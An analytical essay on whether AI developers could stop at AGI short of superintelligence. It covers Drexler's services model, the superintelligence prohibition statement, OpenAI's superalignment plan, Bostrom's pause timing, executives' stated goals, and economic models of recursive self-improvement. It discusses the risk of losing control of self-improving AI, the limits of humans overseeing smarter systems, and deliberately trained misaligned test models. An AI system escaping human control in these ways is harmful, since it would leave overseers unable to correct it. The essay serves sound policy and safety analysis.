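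In Drexler's model, a company could automate research without building a machine that resembles a person. The model doesn't help a company that wants to stop at AGI, because Drexler expects the AI services to become superintelligent. He calls automating research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and he thinks fast basic research would need relatively little human guidance. A company following his model could truthfully deny that it was building an AGI agent and still reach superintelligence. It would also have no obvious point to stop, since no single product would mark the arrival of AGI.

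Developers have also shown more interest in general agents than Drexler's argument suggests. Aguirre reports that the major companies were putting vast resources into autonomy by 2025, a year some of them informally called the "year of the agent". This weakens the hope that commercial incentives alone will keep AI divided into bounded services, though it doesn't refute Drexler, who counted agents with limited tasks among those services. He also warned that advanced services could make dangerous agents easier to build.

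### Prohibiting superintelligence alone

A simpler proposal is to prohibit superintelligence but not AGI. On 22 October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for such a ban, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which they signed, proposes a prohibition on the development of superintelligence. It would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such a system safely and keep it under control, and once there was "strong public buy-in".

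Aguirre directs the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The early signatories included five Nobel laureates, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. More than 50,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and the count later passed 71,000. The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll suggests that the public would accept the conditions, though it comes from the organisation campaigning for them.

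The Statement would leave developers free to build AI tools for medicine, energy, education and other fields. It doesn't mention AGI, so a company could comply with it and still build AI that matches the best human experts, an outcome Aguirre would like to prevent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, sees it as a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology whose developers think it could cause human extinction, and not as a ban in the usual sense.

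How much the prohibition would cover depends on the definition of superintelligence, and the campaign has used two. The Statement's preamble refers to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin (2026), writing for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. A system that narrowly beats everyone at 60% of tasks and is mediocre at the rest would be prohibited under Hardin's definition but allowed under the preamble's, as would some much more capable systems.

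The word "development" is harder still to apply. A ban on development has to stop a training run before anyone knows what it will produce, so an official would need some sign that a particular run might lead to superintelligence. The Statement doesn't include one. Its defenders can reasonably reply that a short public declaration isn't a law, and that people can agree not to rush towards something without agreeing exactly where it begins. But a government that adopted the prohibition would have to choose a measurable limit, such as Aguirre's caps, and deal with the problems of that limit too.

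### Using human-level AI for safety research

Some researchers have wanted to use AI at about human level to make superintelligence safe. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set out the best-known such plan. The company had no reliable way to align a superintelligence (make it follow human intentions), because its existing methods relied on people judging a model's behavior, and people can't reliably judge systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI therefore planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and have it work on aligning more capable systems.

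OpenAI planned to train this researcher with help from other AI systems, which would evaluate work that people found hard to assess. OpenAI would then automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. The company promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and set a four-year deadline of July 2027. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after the two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left.

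The plan treated human-level AI as a stage on the way to superintelligence, and OpenAI never proposed to stop there. The general approach also continued after the team ended. In 2025, Aguirre described letting each AI align the next, more powerful one as AI companies' current strategy, and argued that it can't work. He compared it to a fern that persuades a first-grader to look after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each handover may seem to succeed, but whether the company serves the fern in the end depends on how much its executives happen to care about ferns.

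In the analogy, nobody along the chain can check the next person's work. OpenAI's plan depended on such checks, with AI helping people evaluate better AI. The chain might hold if evaluation keeps pace with capability, so Aguirre's flat "cannot" is too strong. But nobody has shown that evaluation would keep pace all the way to superintelligence, and the burden of proof is on those who want to rely on the chain.

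A developer that tried to pause at this stage would face another problem, because an automated alignment researcher would also be an automated AI researcher. OpenAI described aligning superintelligence as fundamentally a machine learning problem, and an AI that can solve machine learning problems can also help make models more capable.

Managers could respond by assigning every copy to safety work and denying the copies chips for larger training runs. This is feasible because a company knows where its chips are and what they are running. But some safety results would also help make AI more capable. OpenAI, for example, wanted a way to train models on tasks that people find hard to evaluate, and such a method could also remove an obstacle to superintelligence in fields that lack automatic tests.

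### Moving fast, then pausing

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), examines when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best policy ("swift to harbor, slow to berth") is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it in full.

He begins with life expectancy. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch now or never, a launch with probability *x* of killing everyone would raise life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. This threshold only compares average lifespans, so it doesn't mean that a 97% risk would be acceptable.

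Waiting becomes attractive if safety research is reducing the risk. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, which makes life expectancy 80% of 1,400 years, or 1,120 years. About one person in forty would die during a year's delay, so a launch next year would need a risk of about 18% to offer the same life expectancy. Waiting is better if research can reduce the risk by more than those two percentage points in a year. Bostrom's fuller models also account for caring less about the distant future and for disliking gambles with one's life, both of which usually lengthen the optimal delay.

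The case for a pause *after* AGI depends on when safety research progresses fastest. Bostrom assumes the following pattern.

| Period | Length | Progress in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | Depends on the scenario, up to 20 years | Moderate |
| Just after AGI | Weeks to months | Very fast |
| Next | About a year | Fast |
| After that | Several years | Moderate |
| From then on | Indefinite | Very slow |

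If safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can study the actual system and get its help, and then slows as they run out of easy problems, the best pause often lasts from a few months to a few years. In some scenarios, it is even worth hurrying towards AGI to reach the productive period sooner.

Bostrom also models safety tests in which a system's chance of failing equals its actual risk of causing catastrophe. A system with a 20% risk would fail one test in five on average. Such tests can identify a terrible system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In this model, the best policy is to launch after a run of passes and keep working after failures.

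Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has drawn strong moral objections. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as arguing mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds abhorrent. The paper leaves out the interests of future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction and little from a delay. In an online discussion, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend a focus on existing people as the correct view overall, but that it might be one component of a better view.

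Even if one accepts that focus, the paper doesn't show that a developer could hold AI at the level of AGI. Bostrom declines to define AGI and superintelligence precisely because he thinks his argument doesn't depend on the difference. His pause comes after a developer has a system but before it deploys the system at scale, and the developer would use the system for safety work during that time. In his model, safety work steadily lowers the risk from the AI itself. But if the developer also used the system to improve its successor, it could end the pause with a much more capable and less familiar AI, without having launched anything. The pause would work as intended only if the developer also froze or tightly limited capability research.

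The early burst of safety progress is also an assumption. Researchers would plausibly learn a lot from having the real system, but no one has measured how much. Bostrom finds that very slow safety progress usually favours an earlier launch, because there is less to gain by waiting. A developer that found its safety research going badly during the pause could therefore use Bostrom's reasoning to end the pause early, unless the risk was extremely high.

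### Finding the stopping point

A company that has decided to stop at AGI needs to know when it has built it, which is hard to tell because a model's skills are uneven. Suppose a model matches skilled people at everything except remembering what it learned last week. The company can truthfully say that it hasn't built AGI. Then an engineer connects the model to a searchable store of its own notes, the memory problem largely disappears, and the company has AGI without training anything new.

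A model's capability depends partly on its tools. Keep the Future Human suggests that o3, an OpenAI model, might count as an expert in mathematics, programming and some sciences if it had the right tools and surrounding software. An evaluation therefore measures a model together with the tools and computing time that testers gave it, and a customer may later give it more.

The natural remedy is for developers to test each model with the best tools available and stop well before the point that worries them. Aguirre favours this kind of caution because a company that has spent a fortune on a system will feel enormous pressure to use it, even if it turns out to be unsafe. But by stopping that early, the company would give up much of the value of AGI, which was the reason to build AGI and stop there.

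Toby Ord is more hopeful. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he argues that if progress is gradual, people won't need to work out the danger in theory, because they will see it in what existing systems can do. He thinks the United States and China could then agree not to build superintelligence. But he recognises that recursive self-improvement could make progress accelerate sharply, which would leave people less time to see the danger. He also thinks an immediate deal on recursive self-improvement would be harder to reach than an eventual one on superintelligence.

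A developer that wants to stay at AGI has to control recursive self-improvement in particular. An AGI can do general research, which includes AI research, so limiting how capable the system is won't be enough unless the company also limits what it works on. Some limits are easy to state, such as letting the AGI design drugs but forbidding it to train a successor. Much useful work is harder to classify. Halving the computing power needed to run the model is ordinary engineering that any business would welcome, but it also doubles the number of copies that can do AI research on the company's chips.

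## Which of the two do AI companies say they are building?

One of the three "one path" claims is shared intention, meaning that the companies building AGI also intend to build superintelligence. It should be the easiest of the three to check, because executives often talk about their goals. METR notes that several companies have said they intend to build AGI. Since 2024 more of them have named superintelligence as a goal, and in 2026 Google's leaders began to talk about recursive self-improvement, a process with no obvious endpoint. But the companies use these terms differently, so one that adopts a new term may not have changed its plans.

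### OpenAI's move beyond AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter treats AGI as the goal. The company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and OpenAI would consider that mission fulfilled even if its work only helped others achieve this. The charter doesn't mention any later system, but its definition of AGI, based on economically valuable work, sets only a minimum. A superintelligence would also meet that definition, so a company could build either and still comply with the charter's wording.

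In the February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI described the first AGI as one point on a continuum of intelligence and said progress would probably continue from there. Five months later, the company published a plan for aligning superintelligence. AGI's place in the company's plans was becoming less clear. In *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, Goldman (2024) asked where AGI was on the scale, which OpenAI had introduced in July 2024.

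That December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and "matter much less", according to TIME. He expected it to be followed by "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence". His account clearly describes technical continuity but gives little support to causal momentum, since he expected the world to go on mostly as before for some time after AGI.

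A month later, in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was starting to aim beyond that, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He defined neither term. OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), an anniversary post that December, still presented the company's history as a path toward AGI.

OpenAI has since set a more specific target in *Research acceleration* (2026), which gives March 2028 as the goal for an automated AI researcher. Such a system might fall well short of AGI in other occupations, but a company would be unlikely to build one unless it planned to do more AI research. That research could be limited to safety, as in OpenAI's 2023 plan for an automated alignment researcher, but the 2028 target has no such restriction. It therefore suggests more clearly than Altman's remarks about superintelligence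 that OpenAI intends to go beyond AGI.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

For almost seven years, the definition of AGI also affected Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, which would become void once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement through the companies' public announcements. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover the cost of computing. The charter's definition of AGI was too loose to determine when Microsoft's rights would end, because lawyers could argue for years about whether a system outperformed humans at "most" valuable work.

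In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more concrete definition of AGI in 2023. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, or about $100 billion. The Decoder describes this profit test as an addition to a requirement much like the one in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

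Under this test, a system could match skilled people at every cognitive task and still not be an AGI, for example if competitors with similar systems kept prices low. The reported wording also concerned the *ability* to generate profits, so OpenAI wouldn't have needed to earn the money first. Someone would have had to forecast how much a new system could make. Microsoft and OpenAI had opposite interests in that forecast, because OpenAI would no longer have had to share its most valuable technology with Microsoft once it reached AGI.

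The companies revised the process in October 2025. OpenAI would still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. The revision also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI without OpenAI.

This arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms without mentioning AGI. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in force.

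The clause decided who would control the technology OpenAI developed after AGI, and it never obliged anyone to stop there. Control of that later technology would have mattered little if either company had expected development to end at AGI. The clause is also a reason for caution about Altman's claim in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. He may well have believed it, but under the contract with its largest partner, his company stood to gain from having AGI.

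### Other names for the goal

Five other developers describe their goals in terms that don't fit neatly on either side of the line between AGI and superintelligence.

Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023 to understand the true nature of the universe, and he presented a good AGI as the way to do it. That goal gives no reason to stop at AGI. A system as capable as a skilled physicist would be useful, but a more capable one would presumably understand more.

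Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. The company said its only goal and only product would be a safe superintelligence, and it planned to sell nothing before then so that commercial pressure wouldn't distract its researchers. It would probably still have something like an AGI in its laboratory before it had a superintelligence. Sutskever softened the plan in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying there was value in letting the public encounter powerful AI gradually. He also compared the system he had in mind to a very bright teenager who knows little but can learn any job. Such a system might count as an early AGI by some of the stricter definitions.

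Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids both terms. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wrote about "powerful AI" because he thought "AGI" was imprecise and associated with too much science fiction and hype. He described a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

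This is a more ambitious goal than AGI in the usual sense. Even a single copy might count as a superintelligence by Morris and colleagues' lenient standard, and millions of fast, cooperating copies might count as one by Genewein and colleagues' standard. Bostrom's definition is harder to meet, because a system can surpass Nobel laureates without greatly exceeding them. Readers could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic is trying to build a superintelligence, even though Amodei has described the system in more detail than most of his rivals have described theirs.

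Meta changed its wording much as OpenAI did. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in January 2024 that the company's long-term aim was to build general intelligence. In mid-2025 he gathered its AI teams into Meta Superintelligence Labs, and in a letter that July, *Personal Superintelligence*, he proposed to give everyone a superintelligence to help them pursue their own goals. He also wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, though slowly so far. But the letter is mostly about a personal assistant that knows its user well, perhaps through smart glasses. Such an assistant could succeed without surpassing the best humans at anything, so the lab's name is weak evidence of what Meta will build.

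Microsoft's version of superintelligence is the most restricted. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its consumer AI division, announced a superintelligence team in November 2025, days after the revised OpenAI contract let Microsoft work on AGI independently. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he rejected the idea of a race to AGI and described AI that would stay within limits, serve people and often specialise in a field such as medical diagnosis. A superhuman diagnostician with little autonomy would be more like AlphaFold or Aguirre's Tool AI than Bostrom's superintelligence. It would also be less general than the AGI that OpenAI described in 2018, so Microsoft's "superintelligence" could be a more modest goal than AGI.

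### Google's turn to self-improvement

Google has kept using the term AGI for longer than most. "We fully intend that Gemini will be the very first AGI", co-founder Sergey Brin said of the company's family of models in May 2025, according to VentureBeat. On the same stage, Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, thought that reaching AGI might take one or two more breakthroughs, as Kantrowitz (2025) reported in *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling*. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI But Not Beyond It* reports another interview in which Brin could envision Gemini reaching AGI but had no idea what would come next.

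In 2026, Google's leaders began to emphasise recursive self-improvement (RSI) more. Brin pressed the Gemini team to work faster and focus on RSI, according to *Campur Tangan Sergey Brin Makin Besar di Gemini* (2026), an Indonesian summary of Business Insider's reporting. In August, Hassabis handed over the running of Google DeepMind to his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, and became its chair. A Reuters investigation, carried by The Indian Express as *Google’s DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, links the reorganisation to Google's effort to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

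In October, Brin said that Google was starting to step onto the RSI "treadmill", with Gemini models already helping to build their successors. IT之家's *谷歌布林重磅发声*, a Chinese account of a Business Insider article, reports that he said this in a round-table discussion of Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new flagship model. Later that month, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors on an earnings call that he expected "continued acceleration because of RSI" over the next twelve months, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*. The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* also reports that he predicted further acceleration over that period.

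Those remarks sound as if strong recursion has begun, but when Kantrowitz pressed him in *Sundar Pichai*, Pichai described something closer to weak recursion. He said that Google was "pretty far from the end state of RSI" and that AI agents were working alongside its researchers on various parts of model development. Google DeepMind's safety report on Argon found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian article that compares the report with Brin's remark. Pichai's forecast to investors could still come true, since it was about the following year.

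Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that Kavukcuoglu called AGI the company's guiding ambition in a November interview with the Financial Times. He credited self-improvement for the recent gains in Gemini and said that people would continue to oversee the process because of the risk of losing control. AGI is an endpoint, at least in principle, but self-improvement doesn't stop working when a model reaches it.

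### "Super intelligence" in Washington

The American government began using the term "superintelligence" in autumn 2026, usually as two words. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on 25 September, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called it an AI dialogue in its statement the next day. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

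The accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, all of which companies can set up for their current models. In the accord, "super intelligence" means little more than advanced AI. The signatories included Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, and Google, whose AI chief still names AGI as the goal. Signing it is therefore almost no evidence of whether a company plans to build what Bostrom had in mind. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, used a narrower term that September when he announced a bill to ban self-improving AI.

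### Destination or stage?

The table below classifies each company by its leaders' most specific public statements.

| Company | Stated goal | Place of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI that benefits everyone, then superintelligence | A stage |
| Google DeepMind | AGI | The destination, though its methods could go further |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Amodei avoids the term and aims beyond its usual meaning |
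| Meta | Personal superintelligence | Its earlier goal |
| Microsoft | Limited, often specialised superintelligence | A race it says it rejects |
| xAI | Understanding the universe | A means |
| Safe Superintelligence | Safe superintelligence | At most an unreleased stage |

OpenAI intends to go beyond AGI to superintelligence, and Safe Superintelligence probably does too, but that claim is too strong for the whole industry. Google DeepMind comes closest to treating AGI as the end goal, though even its leaders haven't promised in these statements to end capability research once they reach it. Microsoft may want neither AGI nor superintelligence as most researchers understand them.

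There are good reasons to discount what executives say about their goals. A company that promises superintelligence may find it easier to raise money and hire researchers, whatever it expects to build. Efrati reports in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* that Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called RSI a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending. If investors need to believe in self-improvement before they pay for data centres, executives have a motive to describe ordinary progress as self-improvement. A company's goals can also change with the people in charge, as Google's may have in August.

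Hiring and investment are better evidence because they cost money. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. Richard Socher's start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. Another start-up, Discovery Loop, has money and computing power from Google and plans to use its automated research system on its own AI designs first. Pichai told Kantrowitz that Google's cloud business was giving up short-term revenue so that the chips could go to frontier research.

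This spending is stronger evidence that companies intend to automate AI research than that they intend to build superintelligence. A manager can want faster research only to release a better model before a competitor does. Brin is helping to direct Google's effort to automate AI research, and he admits that he doesn't know what comes after AGI.

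## When does AI that improves AI keep accelerating?

Causal momentum, the claim that reaching AGI would itself bring about superintelligence, depends on two opposing effects. Better AI can do more research, which produces better AI. But each improvement uses up some of the easier ideas, so the next one takes more work. Economists have long studied the second effect in other fields, and some have adapted their models to AI that improves AI.

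### The basic model

Software efficiency, *A*, is how much a developer gets out of each chip. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good model. Cumulative research input, *R*, is all the research that has gone into the software so far. The basic model links the two with one formula:

*A* = *R*^*r*

The exponent *r* measures returns to research as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the research quadruples efficiency. If *r* is 0.5, research has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

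Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When *A* doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research proceeds twice as fast. But each doubling of *A* needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

If *r* is exactly 1, that factor is 1 and every doubling takes the same time. Each doubling is shorter than the last if *r* is above 1 and longer if *r* is below 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

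| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of fifth doubling | Time for first five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 24 months | 87 months |
| 1 | The same | 12 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 7.6 months | 48 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3 months | 34 months |

Ideas get harder to find in every row of this table. Even when *r* is 2, each doubling needs 41% more research than the last. Progress accelerates anyway because the AI workforce grows by 100% in the meantime. Evidence that AI research is getting harder therefore doesn't settle whether progress will accelerate.

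*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) uses an even simpler model, in which AI's research ability grows in proportion to its current level. This gives exponential growth, like the row where *r* is 1. Lermen thinks even conservative assumptions lead to exponential growth, but the 0.8 row shows that growth can be slower than exponential even when AI does all the research. Lermen acknowledges that the model assumes AI will overcome bottlenecks such as finite data and diminishing returns.

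If *r* is above 1, the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a limited time. When *r* is 2, they would all be finished after 41 months, and efficiency would be infinite. This is an artefact of the formula, which sets no minimum for the length of a doubling or the computation a task needs. The twentieth doubling would take about 12 hours, far less than it takes to train a large model, and the software would then need only a millionth of the original computation. Some parts of the software can improve far less than that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of low-level code that is 50% efficient, which nobody can improve by more than a factor of two. So *r* would have to fall eventually, and the important question is how many doublings happen before it does.

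Similarly, an *r* below 1 doesn't rule out a large burst of progress. Suppose that *r* is 0.8, that people would double the software's efficiency once a year, and that a huge AI workforce completes the first doubling in one month. Each later doubling takes longer than the one before, but the first eight still take only 16 months in total and make the software 256 times as efficient. People would have needed eight years at their steady pace.

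### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* from the years when people did nearly all the work. If efficiency and research input both grew at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. For example, if efficiency doubled every six months while research input doubled every year, *r* would be 2.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects several measurements of efficiency. The computation needed to train an image recognition system to a given standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models, it halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), not counting improvements that developers make after the main training run. The cost of running a language model fell faster, halving every 3.6 months, but some of that came from cheaper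 hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that efficiency doubles about every six months. It concludes that efficiency has probably grown faster than the research effort behind it, which puts *r* above 1.

Forethought measures research effort by the number of human researchers, but those researchers also had many more chips to experiment with each year. If research input includes chips, it grew faster than the number of researchers, and this estimate of *r* is too high.

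Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, include both. They assume efficiency tripled each year, based on a 2024 estimate for pretraining, the main training run in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. They estimate that staff and chips also roughly tripled each year, so *r* comes out at 1, on the boundary. But they list several other estimates of efficiency growth, and the answer changes a lot depending on which one is right. The last column below is calculated from their figures, assuming research input tripled each year.

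| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | The whole training process | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | The whole training process | 2.1 |

The growth rate of research input is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI is now adding to research that quickly, research input may be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower *r* unless efficiency growth has also sped up.

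The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (2026) are more pessimistic about acceleration. They find that AI progress has sped up, but that each unit of it has required more research spending than the one before. They also estimate a model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an intelligence explosion less likely but still possible, because *r* can be above 1 even as ideas get harder to find.

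A deeper problem with all of these estimates is that they come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic progress has been much faster for large models (2.5-fold a year) than for small ones (1.5-fold). Many of the new methods may therefore help only developers who have enough chips to use them. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once they were good enough for the chips available. A burst of automated research at fixed compute would then produce algorithms that needed more computing power than the developer had.

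Cunningham and colleagues also suggest why the past may be a poor guide. Developers knew they would soon have more chips, so they had good reason to look for methods that worked well at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they could look for different methods, but nobody knows how many they would find.

### When research also needs chips

In the basic model, research takes only labour. But AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. When *A* doubles, a company has twice as many AI researchers but the same number of chips for their experiments.

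How much this matters depends on whether labour and experiment compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, perhaps by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. If they are complements, extra researchers mostly wait for chips. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. The table below shows how much faster research would go with more labour and the same chips, if labour and chips were equally important to begin with.

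| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed with 10 times the labour | Research speed with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 (the boundary) | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 times | 266 times |

In the top row, even an unlimited number of researchers could at most double the speed of research. Progress could then accelerate at fixed compute only if ideas became so much easier to find as the field advanced that even a constant human workforce would produce accelerating progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive this condition in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and consider it fairly implausible.

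In the middle row, research speed grows with the square root of the increase in labour. Each doubling of *A* therefore makes research only 41% faster, and *r* has to be above 2 for progress to accelerate. If *r* were 1.2, each doubling would take 26% longer than the last, whereas in the basic model it would take 11% less time. In the bottom row, chips matter less as labour grows, so eventually *r* only has to be above 1 again.

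Whitfill and Wu also try to measure the elasticity. They use 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They look at how companies responded as computing became cheaper compared with researchers' wages. If a company switches heavily towards the cheaper input, computing and researchers are probably substitutes.

Their main model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that researchers and experiments are strong substitutes. A second model assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's biggest models, so each experiment gets more expensive as those models grow. Its estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.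 The same data support opposite conclusions about an intelligence explosion, depending on how large an experiment has to be.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which particularly weakens the second estimate. Their main estimate also depends on how they calculate the price of computing. A different method lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the complements side of the boundary, though they describe the results of their checks as similar.

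The disagreement is about how better software affects experiments. Forethought argues that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so a company with the same chips could run more and more of them. This argument holds if researchers can keep learning from experiments on models of a given capability. If each new generation of models needs experiments close to its own size, better algorithms will make experiments effectively larger but won't allow more of them. AI systems doing the research could still help if they were better than people at predicting how a large model will behave from tests on small ones.

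People inside the companies tend to think that chips matter more than researchers. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a member of the Gemini team at DeepMind who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". If chips and labour are on the boundary between substitutes and complements, that guess gives chips about 70% of the weight in research and labour 30%. For progress to accelerate at fixed compute, *r* would then have to be above 3.3, which is higher than any value in the table of estimates. This is one person's guess about one company, but it shows how hard the condition is to meet if chips are the main constraint.

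### How much research a better model adds

The basic model also assumes that AI can do every part of AI research, which isn't yet true. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress.

More copies and more capable copies therefore have different effects, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models separately. Better technology lets each chip do more AI research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If research tasks are complements, extra copies help only to a limited extent while people still have to do some of the tasks, so it becomes important to expand the range of tasks AI can do. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so its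 conditions for an explosion are probably too easy to meet.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much extra research effort a company gets when its AI becomes slightly more capable, whatever the reason. This lets them avoid modeling each task. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. One ECI point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive Anthropic models.

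The calculation starts from the historical trend that models gain one point for about every 15% increase in effective compute. If *r* is 1, getting that 15% from better software takes about 15% more research. So if a model that is one point better raises research effort by more than 15%, it adds more than the next point requires, and progress accelerates without more chips or staff. If it adds less, acceleration can't sustain itself.

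They then compare this threshold with the productivity gain at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey probably overstated the gain, so the real figure may be lower.

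The 15% threshold assumes that *r* is 1, so the comparison is less reassuring than it looks. If efficiency really grew tenfold a year while research input tripled, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. If efficiency grew only 2.5-fold, the threshold would be about 18%. Cunningham and colleagues say that their calibration is very rough and that they expect the gain per point to be rising. An average since early 2025 would not show a recent increase.

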